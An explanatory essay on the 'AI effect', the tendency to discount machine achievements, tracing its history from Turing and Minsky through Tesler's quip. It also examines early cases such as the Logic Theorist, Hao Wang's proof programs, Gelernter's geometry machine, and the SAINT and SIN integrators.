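# The AI effect: how the definition of intelligence shifts after each machine achievement

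## What the AI effect is and where the name comes from

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine performs it. For example, people used to see quick, accurate arithmetic as a sign of a good mind, and intelligence tests included it. According to *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), once calculating machines let most people get sums right, people stopped treating arithmetic as part of intelligence, and it became less common in the tests. The paper argues that people call a behaviour intelligent only while it is both valuable and rare, and correct sums were still valuable but no longer rare. It adds, more tentatively, that spellcheckers and search engines may now be having the same effect on spelling and general knowledge.

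Writers use the phrase for at least three things. Wikipedia's *AI effect* puts two of them into one sentence, a change in the definition of AI and a change in the concept of intelligence. Discounting happens when someone judges an achievement, after the event, to be little or no evidence of intelligence. Redefinition happens when someone has said that a particular achievement would show a machine to be intelligent, then changes that criterion (the "goalpost" in popular usage) after a machine has met it. Relabelling happens when people stop calling a working technique "AI" and treat it as ordinary computing.

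Suppose a program beats the champion at a board game. A spectator who dismisses the win because the machine merely calculated faster is discounting it. If the same spectator wrote ten years earlier that winning this game would prove a machine intelligent, and now asks for a good conversation instead, they are redefining intelligence. A spectator who never thought the game was a good test may dismiss the win without redefining anything. If a company later sells the program's method as scheduling software and never mentions AI, it is relabelling the method, which can happen without anyone involved having an opinion about intelligence.

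Some definitions of the effect also imply whether the shift is justified. Bernardo Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, defines it as assuming that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassifying the task once they succeed. This definition implies that the people judging the machines are inconsistent. *AI Evaluation* (2014) applies the name to tasks that drop out of AI after machines solve them "without full-fledged intelligence". Dropping the task then looks like a correction, because the machine had no real intelligence to begin with. Which description fits is disputed and may well differ from case to case, so the definition at the start of this section is neutral.

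### Algorithms, search trees and heuristics

Arguments about a machine's success usually turn on how the program worked, and a few technical terms come up in nearly all of them.

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or machine can follow without using judgment. Long division, as schools teach it, is an algorithm. Every computer program carries out algorithms, so the complaint that a machine "only followed an algorithm" applies equally to impressive programs and dull ones.

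A search tree shows the possible choices and what follows from each. In noughts and crosses, the tree starts from the empty board and has nine branches, one for each possible first move. Each of those splits into eight for the replies, and so on. That gives at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 ways of filling the board, and somewhat fewer real games, because many end early. A computer can examine all of them in a moment, but larger problems can have far more paths. With *b* options at each step and *d* steps to look ahead, the tree has *b* to the power *d* paths. Thirty options and six steps make 729 million paths, and two more steps make about 656 billion. Brute-force search means examining very many possibilities with little selection among them.

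A heuristic is a rule of thumb that guides a search towards promising options without guaranteeing success. For example, a driver without a map may prefer roads that point towards the destination, which usually helps but fails at a river with no bridge. A program that keeps only the three most promising options out of thirty at each step has 729 paths to examine over six steps instead of 729 million, but it may discard the one path that leads to the answer. Many people find this kind of selection closer to thought than examining every option, so their judgment of a program afterwards depends heavily on how much it relied on each.

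### Turing's two observers

The British mathematician Alan Turing described the psychology of the effect before there were programs that could produce it. His 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, *Intelligent Machinery*, closes with a section headed "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept". He wrote there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". One person may therefore see intelligence in an object where another does not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour".

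Turing had chess in mind. The report describes what he called a paper machine, a set of written rules that a person carries out by hand with pencil and paper. Playing against such a machine, he remarked, gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive. He proposed a small experiment in which a weak player faces either another weak player or the paper machine, without seeing which, and has to tell them apart. This experiment includes both observers. The opponent sees only the moves, while the person working the rules sees every step that produced them and has much less reason to feel that the machine is alive.

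The AI effect is closely related to Turing's remark, but it describes a change in one person, or one public, over the years, whereas Turing compared two people looking at one machine at the same time. Publication connects the two, because once the inventors explain their method, everybody who reads the explanation can become the second observer. Turing also left open which observer is right, so his remark does not imply that the second lost sight of something real that the first had seen.

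Gonçalves reads the passage as anticipating two errors, and calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with more understanding than it has. On this reading, the passage also explains why Turing wanted judges who were not experts on machines for his 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Gonçalves suggests that experts would have been too ready to explain the intelligence away, and that a verdict from ordinary people would mark a real change in how the public spoke about machines. The 1948 passage shows that Turing knew of the tendency to explain intelligence away, but the claim that it governed his choice of judges is an inference, though a reasonable one.

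### Armer, Minsky and Raphael

Others had similar thoughts over the next two decades. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that skilful chess by a machine would force people either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow their concept of thinking. By 1960 working programs existed, and Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, surveyed the debate about them in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. Armer thought "Can machines think?" was a bad question because it demanded a yes or a no. He proposed a continuum of intelligence with many dimensions for placing both people and machines. This makes the dispute somewhat less heated, because someone who rates a machine lower on one dimension after learning how it works has revised an estimate rather than moved a single dividing line.

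Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research in the United States, wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that "intelligence" seemed to mean little more than a set of performances that people respect but do not understand. He compared it with depth in mathematics, where a theorem often looks trivial once one has grasped the proof. Minsky also saw that if understanding a mechanism is enough to remove the intelligence, a complete account of the human brain would remove it from people too. Few critics of machine intelligence would accept that, so their objection has to concern the particular mechanism, not just the fact that someone has explained it. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, similarly observed in 1966 that a program's magic crumbles once somebody explains its workings plainly.

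Bertram Raphael is credited with a different point, that AI is a collective name for problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". Raphael took his doctorate under Minsky and, according to Wikipedia's *Bertram Raphael*, directed the Artificial Intelligence Center at SRI, a research institute in California, from 1970 to 1973. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, attributed the remark to him in a 1971 paper. This evidence is second-hand but good, because Michie worked in the same small field and published the remark when Raphael could have objected.

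Garson O'Toole, who runs the quotation-tracing website Quote Investigator, puts Raphael's remark first in a dated list of such sayings in *Quote* (2024), a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Wikipedia follows him in treating the remark as the earliest known expression of the AI effect. This is true of the joke about the field's name, but Turing and Minsky had made the point about intelligence long before. Raphael was describing how his own field chose its problems, not mocking critics, and one of his contributions fits the description. He helped invent A*, a search method that ranks unfinished routes by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Programmers now treat it as a standard computing method for finding shortest paths.

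### What Tesler said

The best-known version of the idea comes from Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on text editors and user interfaces at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Most people know it from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a widely read book about minds, mathematics and machines, which gives "Tesler's Theorem" as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler wrote on the *CV* page of his website that in about 1970 he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

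The two sentences have different subjects, though they look like variants of one joke. Hofstadter's version is about the label of a research field, and it can be true without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Mathematicians take a conjecture off the list of open problems once someone proves it, but they still consider it mathematics. A field that reserves its name for unsolved problems does much the same thing. This is relabelling, in the terms used above, and Raphael had already described it.

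Tesler's own wording concerns intelligence itself. Read literally, it defines intelligence as whatever machines have not yet done. Once a machine performs a task, that task no longer counts as intelligence, so no machine could ever meet the criterion.

Tesler was describing other people's view, not his own. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its allegedly unique intelligence, so for them whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence. The mention of animals matters because nobody programs an animal or can read its source code. If people also lower their opinion of an ability when an animal turns out to have it, then the discovery of a mechanism cannot be the whole explanation, and some wish to keep a place for human beings must also play a part. The version about AI leaves all of this out.

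Tesler is the best source for what he meant, but the page is weaker evidence for the exact words he used around 1970, because it gives his later recollection and no document from the time. The earliest printed version on O'Toole's list is Hofstadter's. The corrected wording appears on the list only from 2017, when Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, credited it to Tesler. The misquotation is still more common, and Wikipedia states the theorem in Hofstadter's form and mentions Tesler's objection only in a footnote.

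### McCorduck, McCarthy and the name

Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the first AI researchers for her history *Machines Who Think* (1979), turned the joke into a historical claim. Every time somebody worked out how to make a computer do something, she wrote, whether playing good checkers or solving simple and relatively informal problems, "there was a chorus of critics" to say that it was not thinking. She presents this discounting as having no exceptions. She also described an "odd paradox" in which fields that had a use for AI's practical successes absorbed them, leaving AI researchers with only the failures, "the tough nuts that couldn't yet be cracked". Minsky later gave much the same account of this relabelling. He wrote that a useful discovery soon became a specialty with its own name, and outsiders then wondered why the central field made so little progress.

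Both passages are McCorduck's own words, but their accuracy is harder to establish. "Every time" is a strong claim, and she doesn't name the critics in her "chorus". Testing the claim in a given case means finding out who the critics were and whether they had ever expected anything different.

The joke became common in the 1980s. O'Toole's list includes three anonymous versions: "If it's useful, it isn't AI" from May 1982, "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" from that September, and "If it works, it isn't AI" from 1984. They differ in meaning, although people treat them as interchangeable. A technique can be useful to people who have no idea how it works, and a well-understood program can be useless. Only the second version relates to Turing's observer who has found out the rules. Thirteen of the list's fifteen entries are about what counts as AI, and only two, McCorduck's and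 the corrected Tesler, are about thinking or intelligence. That proportion is partly due to the search, since O'Toole was looking for the origin of a saying about the label. Still, it shows how easily a remark about a field's vocabulary can be mistaken for evidence that people keep changing their standard for intelligence.

O'Toole was tracing the saying "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Many books credit it, on thin evidence, to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name in 1955. O'Toole found the line in books by Nick Bostrom (2014), Melanie Mitchell (2019) and Mustafa Suleyman (2023), which all rely on a single 2012 article by the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. The earliest attribution to McCarthy he could find came from another computer scientist, Bertrand Meyer, in October 2011, the month McCarthy died. Nearly the same sentence had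 appeared in print without an author 27 years earlier, and in 1988 someone had credited it to Edward Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer. McCarthy may well have said it, but he probably wasn't the first.

McCarthy's claim to the name "AI effect" is weaker still, and who coined it remains unknown. Wikipedia reports that Edward Geist credited McCarthy with coining the term in a 2016 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and cites no earlier source. But the software company Stottler Henke had already used the term in a glossary that a web archive captured in May 2008. The glossary used it to describe how the benefits of AI in software go largely unnoticed, which is relabelling. Tesler wrote only that "others" had since given his observation that name, and did not mention McCarthy.

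### Four questions to put to a case

To show that people really do move their standards, we need evidence from particular episodes, not just an often-repeated saying. For each episode, we need to know what people said beforehand that a success would show, how the machine succeeded, who said what afterwards, and whether the reason for discounting the success could have been given in advance.

Saying that a task takes intelligence in people is different from saying that a machine which performs it will be intelligent, so the earlier statements need careful reading. The standard definitions of AI differ in the same way. McCarthy's, as *AI Evaluation* quotes it, is the science and engineering of "making intelligent machines". Minsky's is the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, and a machine can meet this definition without having any intelligence.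 Performing a task may be a good proxy for a broader ability in people, because the two go together, but a poor one in machines. A person who said in 1950 that chess takes intelligence, and in 2000 that a chess computer has none, has not necessarily contradicted themselves.

If a program succeeds at a task by a method no human could use, its success may not indicate the broader ability that the task was meant to test. Learning the method is then a reason to reconsider what the success shows. But a critic has to explain which feature of the method matters. As Minsky warned, pointing to a mechanism is not enough, because every success has one and so does every brain.

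After a machine achievement, who comments matters as much as what they say. Intelligence has been redefined only if the same person, or at least the same institution, held one standard before the achievement and a different one after it. When enthusiasts say in one decade that a game will settle whether machines can be intelligent, and sceptics say in another that it settles nothing, the public standard seems to have moved even though no individual has changed position. Gonçalves gives an example from the very beginning of the debate. Turing was at first content to use chess as a test of machine intelligence. In 1949 two of his critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, pressed him to require mastery of language instead, because chess is bound by rules. No machine played chess well at the time, so anyone who repeated their objection half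 a century later, after a machine had beaten the world champion, was applying an old standard.

That example also shows why the timing of the reason is the hardest of the four things to establish and the most useful. If critics gave the objection in advance, there was no shift. If they could have done so but waited until the machine succeeded, it is fair to suspect special pleading. Gonçalves, who holds that language models have now passed Turing's test, raises a similar suspicion by asking who, before they passed it, would have claimed that learning and using language requires no intelligence. The sayings leave out a third possibility. Sometimes nobody could have known that a method so unlike human thought would work until the machine succeeded, so people who change their minds then are responding to evidence.

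## The Logic Theorist, 1956: the first machine proofs and their reception

The earliest case is the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation wrote it in 1955 and 1956 with Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica* (1910–13), in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from a few axioms of logic. Newell and Simon's *The Logic Theory Machine* (1956) contrasted the program with the systematic algorithms that computers ordinarily ran. They wrote that the program relied on heuristics similar to those observed in people solving problems. Simon went further in class, according to his student Edward Feigenbaum, who remembered him announcing in January 1956 that he and Newell had invented a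 thinking machine over Christmas.

O'Leary (1991), in *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, calls the Logic Theorist the first published example of a program that proved theorems, but notes that Martin Davis had written a program in 1954 that proved theorems about addition. Davis did not publish his results, and later joked that the program's great triumph was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. His program followed a complete, systematic procedure, and its limited results gave some reason in 1956 to doubt that such procedures would get far.

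Few people had said in advance what a machine proof would show. In a paper he finished in 1958, the logician Hao Wang, whose own programs appear below, wrote that calculation follows exact rules, whereas finding proofs seems to depend on shortcuts that people reach through "intuition, insight, experience". This general attitude, he wrote, had discouraged responsible scientists from trying to mechanise the search for proofs.

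Newell and Simon chose the propositional calculus, the part of logic that deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Since the early 1920s, logicians had been able to test any formula in it with a truth table, which lists every combination of true and false for the statements in the formula. If the formula is true in every row, it is a theorem. Logicians therefore didn't think it took insight to find out whether a formula was a theorem, but deriving it from the axioms still seemed to require insight.

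According to *Problem-Solving*, Lewis's review of Simon's autobiography, Newell and Simon first tried geometry and chess. They turned to the logic of *Principia* after realising that geometry and chess both depend on perception, which was harder to simulate than any other mental process. People considered proving theorems in logic highly intellectual, but it did not require perception.

### How the program found a proof

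*Principia* treats "p implies q" as an abbreviation for "not-p or q". It starts from five axioms, among them "(p or p) implies p" and "(p or q) implies (q or p)". The Logic Theorist stored these axioms together with theorems it had already proved. Given a new theorem to prove, it worked backwards, using three main methods to search its store for something from which the theorem would follow.

Substitution looks for a stored formula that becomes the goal when other expressions replace its letters. The program could also rewrite "implies" as "or" and back again, using the definition. Theorem 2.01 of *Principia* needs nothing else. It states that (p implies not-p) implies not-p, or in other words that a statement which implies its own falsity is false. The proof has three lines:

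1. (A or A) implies A. This is an axiom.
2. (not-p or not-p) implies not-p. This puts not-p in place of A throughout.
3. (p implies not-p) implies not-p. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p".

The program found the lines by comparing the axiom with the goal. The goal ends in not-p and the axiom ends in A, so A has to be not-p. The two formulas then differ only on the left, where one has "or" and the other has "implies", and the definition removes that difference.

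Chaining applies to goals of the form "a implies c". The program looks for a stored theorem "a implies b" and then tries to prove "b implies c". For example, to prove "p implies p", it can start from the earlier theorem "p implies (p or p)". It then needs only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom. The program can also chain from the other end, starting with a theorem "b implies c" and looking for "a implies b".

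Detachment works on any goal. To prove B, the program looks for a stored theorem "A implies B" and makes A its new goal. Suppose the goal is "p or not-p", the law of the excluded middle. Substituting not-p for p and p for q in the axiom "(p or q) implies (q or p)" gives "(not-p or p) implies (p or not-p)", which ends in the goal. The new goal is "not-p or p", which by the definition of implication is "p implies p", the theorem in the last example.

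Without some restraint, detachment would generate new subgoals forever. The axiom "(p or p) implies p" ends in a single letter, so it fits every goal. From the goal B it produces "B or B", then "(B or B) or (B or B)", and so on. The heuristics were meant to keep the program away from such paths. For example, before trying to match two formulas in detail, it compared rough features, such as how many different letters each contained and how deeply the brackets were nested, and skipped the pair if these differed. This saved a great deal of time, but the program sometimes discarded a formula that would have led to a proof.

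People ran the program before a computer did. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Simon's recollection of an evening in January 1956 when he gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students, and gave each of them an index card. Some cards held the rules for one part of the program, and others held part of its memory. This was Turing's paper machine with several people acting as the clerk. Turing's remark suggests that seeing the mechanism so clearly would make Simon less inclined to call the result thinking, but he continued to do so.

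Running on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems its makers gave it from chapter 2 of *Principia*. In most of the 14 failures it ran out of time or memory, though its makers knew of one theorem it could not prove and suspected another. Theorem 2.45, "not-(p or q) implies not-p", took 12 minutes. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reports that the program found a new proof of theorem 2.85 that its makers judged better than Russell and Whitehead's. The same page is too generous in saying that the program proved theorems as well as a talented mathematician, since these are short exercises from the very start of a long book and it failed at more than a quarter of them.

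### Russell's letters and the journal's refusal

Simon sent Russell the first report in October 1956. Russell replied that he was delighted to know that a machine could now do *Principia*, and wished that he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand". Lewis's account shows that Russell was answering Simon's first letter, and that Simon reported the program's improvement on one of Russell's proofs in a second letter, in September 1957. Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010), citing a biography of Simon, mistakenly places Russell's remark after he heard about the improved proof.

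In that second letter, Simon wrote that the machine had found a "beautifully simple proof" in less than five minutes. He added that perhaps schoolboys should not hear of it, and that the learned man and the wise man are not always the same person. In his answer, reproduced on the Portal Site for Russellian in Japan, Russell said he was delighted by this example of the machine's superiority to Whitehead and himself. He said he understood why the facts should be kept from schoolboys, who could not be expected to learn to do sums once they knew that machines did them better.

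Lewis finds a "sardonic touch" in both replies and thinks Simon missed it. That is plausible, especially as Russell put proofs on the same level as sums. But Simon had made the jokes about schoolboys and about learning and wisdom first, so Russell was partly just playing along. One sentence of the 1956 reply is easier to interpret. According to BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, he was "quite willing to believe" that a machine could do everything in deductive logic. That went well beyond what the machine had achieved, but Russell offered no opinion on whether it was thinking. Someone who regards deduction as mechanical could believe this without conceding anything about minds.

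Newell, Shaw and Simon also wrote up the new proof for the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* and listed the Logic Theorist as an author. The journal rejected the paper, and accounts differ on why. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* reports that the journal was evidently unwilling to publish a paper co-written by a machine. Wikipedia says the journal objected that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable. The first reason would mean that the editors held the machine to a different standard from a person, whereas a research journal in logic could be expected to reject a human author's paper for the second. Neither account quotes the editors' letter, so the rejection is weak evidence of prejudice against machines.

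### Hao Wang's systematic procedure

The most damaging criticism came from Wang, who himself wanted machines to do mathematics. He was teaching at Oxford and spent the summer of 1958 at an IBM laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, learning to program an IBM 704. His *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) describes the three programs he wrote there. The first proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes. Input and output took twelve-thirteenths of that time, so the proving took less than three minutes.

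Wang's program worked on lines with an arrow in the middle and did not use the axioms of *Principia*. Such a line holds if, whenever everything to the left of the arrow is true, at least one thing on the right is true. The program found the first connective in a line ("and", "or", "not", "implies" or "if and only if") and applied the one rule that removed it, which left one or two simpler lines. It repeated this until only single letters remained. A line of single letters holds if the same letter appears on both sides.

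Theorem 2.01 shows the difference from the Logic Theorist. Wang's procedure starts by turning the main "implies" into an arrow:

p implies not-p → not-p

An "implies" statement is true if its first part is false or its second part is true, so the rule splits the line in two:

- not-p → not-p
- → not-p, p

The rule for "not" moves a statement to the other side of the arrow and drops the "not". Applying it twice to the upper line and once to the lower one gives p → p in both. Since p appears on both sides of the arrow, the theorem holds. If one branch had ended in p → q, the program would have reported that the formula is not a theorem, with p true and q false as the counterexample.

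Wang's program never has to choose a promising path. Every step removes a connective, so the process must end in either a proof or a disproof. The Logic Theorist had to search because it used detachment, which lets a proof of B pass through any statement A, even one far longer than B. In the 1930s the logicians Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had found ways to set up logic without such detours, so that no step is more complicated than the conclusion. Wang adapted their work for a computer.

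Wang's program proved the same 52 theorems in under five minutes, or less than half a minute without input and output. Theorem 2.45, which had taken the Logic Theorist 12 minutes, took about three seconds. Theorem 2.31, on regrouping three statements joined by "or", took about six seconds, and the Logic Theorist had given up on it after 23 minutes. The two programs ran on different computers, but a faster machine would not explain why Wang's method always reached an answer and the Logic Theorist's did not.

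Newell, Shaw and Simon had considered automatic procedures and rejected them. They argued that truth tables do not yield a proof in Whitehead and Russell's sense. Generating proofs one after another would yield one, but they estimated that it would take thousands of years to reach theorem 2.45. Wang replied that they had compared heuristics with a particularly inefficient algorithm. He compared their approach to killing a chicken with a butcher's knife, and added that they had "failed even to kill the chicken". His own program computed a proof of 2.45 in less than a quarter of a second, and he could not see why it was less acceptable as a proof.

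Newell, Shaw and Simon had a case that Wang's program solved a different problem, since it did not derive the theorems from Russell and Whitehead's axioms. But anyone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, and to have a proof that others can check, has no reason to prefer the harder problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon's broader claim, that only heuristics could make the problem manageable, was wrong for this part of logic.

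Wang did accept that partial strategies would be worth studying where no general algorithm exists, or no efficient one. The predicate calculus, which adds "for all" and "there exists", is one such case, because Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide every formula in it. Yet even the predicate-calculus theorems in *Principia* turned out to be easy. Wang's third program proved about 85 per cent of the more than 150 theorems in about an hour. He completed an improved version in the summer of 1959. In *Computation, Logic, Philosophy*, he recalls that it proved all of the more than 350 theorems in the logical part of *Principia* in 8.4 minutes.

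This worked because none of the theorems required the full predicate calculus. After routine rearrangement, they all had a form in which no "there exists" governs a "for all", as in "Everybody knows somebody" but not "There is somebody whom everybody knows". An algorithm can decide every formula of this kind. The discovery surprised Wang, who took it as a hint that most of the theorems people have found are among the easier ones, even for machines.

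### Simulating thought and finding proofs

Newell and Simon answered that speed did not matter, because their aim had always been to model how people think, not to find proofs quickly. Earlier documents support this. The 1956 report already compared the program's heuristics with human ones, and Simon's first letter to Russell, written two years before Wang first used a computer, described the work as "simulating certain human problem-solving processes".

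A model of human thinking should be judged by whether it has difficulty with the same problems as people and makes the same kinds of mistakes, rather than by its speed. By that standard, Wang's program is a poor model because it performs too well. The Logic Theorist's 14 failures are not necessarily a defect, but they count in its favour only if people fail at the same theorems for similar reasons. Newell and Simon later collected such evidence by asking students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they designed their next program, the General Problem Solver, to fit the recordings.

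The reply doesn't cover everything Simon and Newell had claimed. In a lecture published in 1958, they declared that there were now "machines that think, that learn and that create". Besides their better-known forecast about chess, they predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The Robbins proof, the usual example of a program settling a problem that had defeated mathematicians, came in 1996. Which method finds proofs fastest matters a great deal for a forecast about theorems, whether or not people think that way.

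### The isosceles triangle

Herbert Gelernter and his colleagues at IBM applied heuristics to school geometry. Their Geometry Theorem Machine, which was running by 1959, worked backwards from the goal as the Logic Theorist did, but it also used a diagram, which the user supplied as coordinates. Before trying to prove that two angles were equal, the program measured them in the diagram, much as a pupil would with a drawing, and dropped the attempt if they were unequal. This helped far more than comparing the shapes of formulas, because most of the steps that might lead to a goal are false in the figure.

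The proof that made this line of work famous shows that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, the angles at B and C are equal too. Euclid proved this by extending the sides and drawing further lines, and school textbooks usually cut the triangle down the middle. The machine's proof compares triangle ABC with triangle ACB, the same triangle with its corners read in the other order, and adds no lines. AB in the first equals AC in the second, AC in the first equals AB in the second, and the angle at A is common to both. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent, and the angle at B equals the angle at C.

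When this proof appeared around 1960, many people took it to show that computers could be creative, according to ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012). Deakin's *From Pappus to today* (2016) opens a history of the proof with a writer who used the story to accuse schools of suppressing children's creative instincts. The writer complained that millions of children had learned the usual proof and apparently none had found this one.

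It is doubtful that the proof was new or that a machine found it. The proof is traditionally credited to Pappus of Alexandria, in the fourth century. Futility Closet's *Self Study* (2016) says Pappus suggested picking the triangle up and flipping it over. Writers usually credit Gelernter's program with rediscovering the proof, but ThatsMaths says only that a computer "allegedly" did so. Marvin Minsky, who had not heard of Pappus, recalled finding it himself in 1956 while working through by hand what a geometry program would do.

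Even if a program did find the proof, the fact that its programmers did not know the proof would not be enough to make it creative. That fact would show that the program was not returning a stored answer, and it is a fair reply to the old complaint that computers can only do what people tell them to do. But Wang had not seen the 200-odd proofs that his first program printed either. If being new to the programmer were enough, all of those proofs would be creative, even though they came from a procedure with no choices in it.

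The philosopher Margaret Boden later distinguished ideas that are new to the mind that has them from ideas that are new in history. The triangle proof could be new only in the first sense, but so is much of what we admire in a clever child. Her more serious doubt was about how the program reached the proof. Pappus saw that one can lift a triangle out of the plane and turn it over. The program reached its elegant result because its rule about pairs of triangles did not require the two to be different, which a human geometer would have taken for granted.

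The program printed the triangle proof like any other, and people picked it out as beautiful, just as Simon and his colleagues had picked out the proof of theorem 2.85. Wang's second program was designed to mechanise part of this judgment. It made up formulas from scratch, tested about 14,000 in an hour, and was meant to keep only the nontrivial theorems. It kept about 1,000, a result Wang called disappointing because his rules for recognising triviality were too crude. In 1958 machines could produce many proofs, but they were poor at telling which results were worth having. That weakness is a better reason not to call them creative than the fact that they followed rules.

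### The four questions

Most of the people who said beforehand that proving theorems would show a machine was thinking were the ones building the Logic Theorist. None of the critics discussed here is on record as accepting that criterion, so this is not a case of redefining intelligence. Logicians considered the propositional calculus a poor test of insight well before 1956, and Russell's letters are consistent with that.

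Wang discounted the Logic Theorist because his own, duller program did the job better. Many people discount a machine's success because they want to keep something for human beings, but Wang wanted to hand more of mathematics over to machines, and spoke of "buying originality with plodding". Critics of AI then used his result. Wang complained in the 1980s that Hubert Dreyfus and Joseph Weizenbaum cited only the less interesting part of his work, and only to berate Newell, Shaw and Simon, while AI enthusiasts ignored him altogether. Successful programs often stop being called AI, but Wang's were long thought too specialised to be AI in the first place. In 1982 he won a prize for automatic theorem proving from an international AI organisation and took it as a sign that the field was finally accepting him.

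A logician who knew the literature could have told Newell and Simon in advance that their theorems did not need heuristics, which was most of Wang's objection. Truth tables were more than thirty years old in 1956, and Herbrand and Gentzen had published their methods in the 1930s. But it took a computer to show how little time the systematic method needed in practice, and no one, including Wang, had known that all the predicate-calculus theorems in *Principia* were of such an easy kind. Wang suggested that such things had gone unnoticed because much of the strategy people use to look for proofs had always been mechanical, and before there were fast machines they had little reason to spell it out.

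## Symbolic integration: how working techniques stopped being called AI

Hao Wang could outdo the Logic Theorist because logicians already had a systematic procedure for proving its theorems. AI researchers also took up the integrals of first-year calculus, for which no such procedure existed. Differentiation finds the rate at which a function changes, and it has a rule for every way of combining functions, so a careful student always gets an answer. *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965–1975* (Corless, Norman and colleagues, 2025) traces programs for differentiation back to 1953, before the name "artificial intelligence" existed. Integration starts from the rate of change and recovers the function, and it has no general rule even for the product of two simple functions. It seemed to need something closer to thought, because students learn a table of standard results and a collection of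 tricks, then have to judge which trick suits the problem.

### How SAINT solved an integral

James Slagle wrote SAINT, the Symbolic Automatic INTegrator, at MIT for his doctorate under Marvin Minsky, and presented it in *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus* (1961). Joel Moses, who wrote SAINT's successor as a student, says in his memoir *My Life* (2007) that Slagle wanted to test the theory that problem solving is a search through a tree of smaller problems.

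Slagle tried the program on 86 integrals. It solved all 32 he had chosen himself and 52 of the 54 he took from MIT's freshman calculus exams. The exam problems took an average of two minutes each. He rated the program at about the level of a good college freshman.

MIT's *The Spirit Of The Undertaking*, a set of lecture slides, describes how SAINT solved integrals. The program had a table of 26 standard forms that it could integrate in one step. It also had eight "algorithmic" transformations that were always worth making, such as splitting the integral of a sum into separate integrals, and ten "heuristic" transformations that might not help. When SAINT had several unsolved integrals, it worked first on those with the fewest levels of nested functions.

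The best-known example is the integral of x⁴/(1 − x²)^(5/2).

1. Nothing in the table fits. The expression 1 − x² suggests substituting x = sin y, because 1 − sin² y = cos² y. Then dx = cos y dy and the denominator becomes cos⁵ y, which leaves the integral of sin⁴ y/cos⁴ y. This is a heuristic step, since the resemblance doesn't guarantee that the substitution will help.
2. There are now three ways to continue. The integrand equals tan⁴ y, and it also equals 1/cot⁴ y. Alternatively, substituting z = tan(y/2) turns the problem into the integral of 32z⁴/((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴). The preference for shallow nesting counts against the last of these.
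3. In the integral of tan⁴ y, substituting z = tan y gives the integral of z⁴/(1 + z²). This is another heuristic step.
4. Polynomial division is algorithmic. It turns z⁴/(1 + z²) into z² − 1 + 1/(1 + z²), and the first two terms integrate to z³/3 − z.
5. For the last term, substituting w = arctan z leaves the integral of 1, which is w.

Undoing the substitutions gives ⅓ tan³(arcsin x) − tan(arcsin x) + arcsin x. A student would simplify this to x³/(3(1 − x²)^(3/2)) − x/√(1 − x²) + arcsin x. SAINT also took a step along the cotangent path, which proved unnecessary.

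SAINT seems to have needed little search, although the slides describe its method as "lots of search and backtracking". According to the same slides, it set up an average of 5.3 subgoals over the 84 problems it solved and left only 1.25 of them unused. The heuristics were probably good, and examination questions probably leave few ways to go wrong. Moses thought the search trees grew too large mainly in problems with trigonometric functions.

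### SIN and Minsky's objection

Moses came to MIT in 1963 hoping to improve on SAINT. Minsky at first refused because he wanted each student to apply AI to a new field. Bertram Raphael's remark about AI as a collection of unsolved problems fits this policy. Moses got permission about a year later, and by then he had lost faith in search. He thought a program should contain an expert's knowledge, but others told him that giving it knowledge beyond the basic axioms was like cheating.

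Moses's program SIN, for Symbolic INtegrator, worked in three stages. The first looked for a function accompanied by its derivative. In x·e^(x²), for example, the derivative of x² is 2x and the factor x is half of that, so the integral is ½e^(x²). Moses estimated that this stage would handle about 80 per cent of problems met in practice. The second stage had 11 specialised methods and focused on recognising which one suited the form of the integral. Problems that remained unsolved went to the third stage, which was slower and more general. SIN always stopped because each new subproblem was simpler than the one before, whereas SAINT could in some cases have searched forever.

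Slagle was unimpressed by the first description of SIN and sent Moses a dozen integrals that he believed it could not do. Moses was depressed for several days before he thought of running SIN on them. It solved each one in under a second, using only its first stage.

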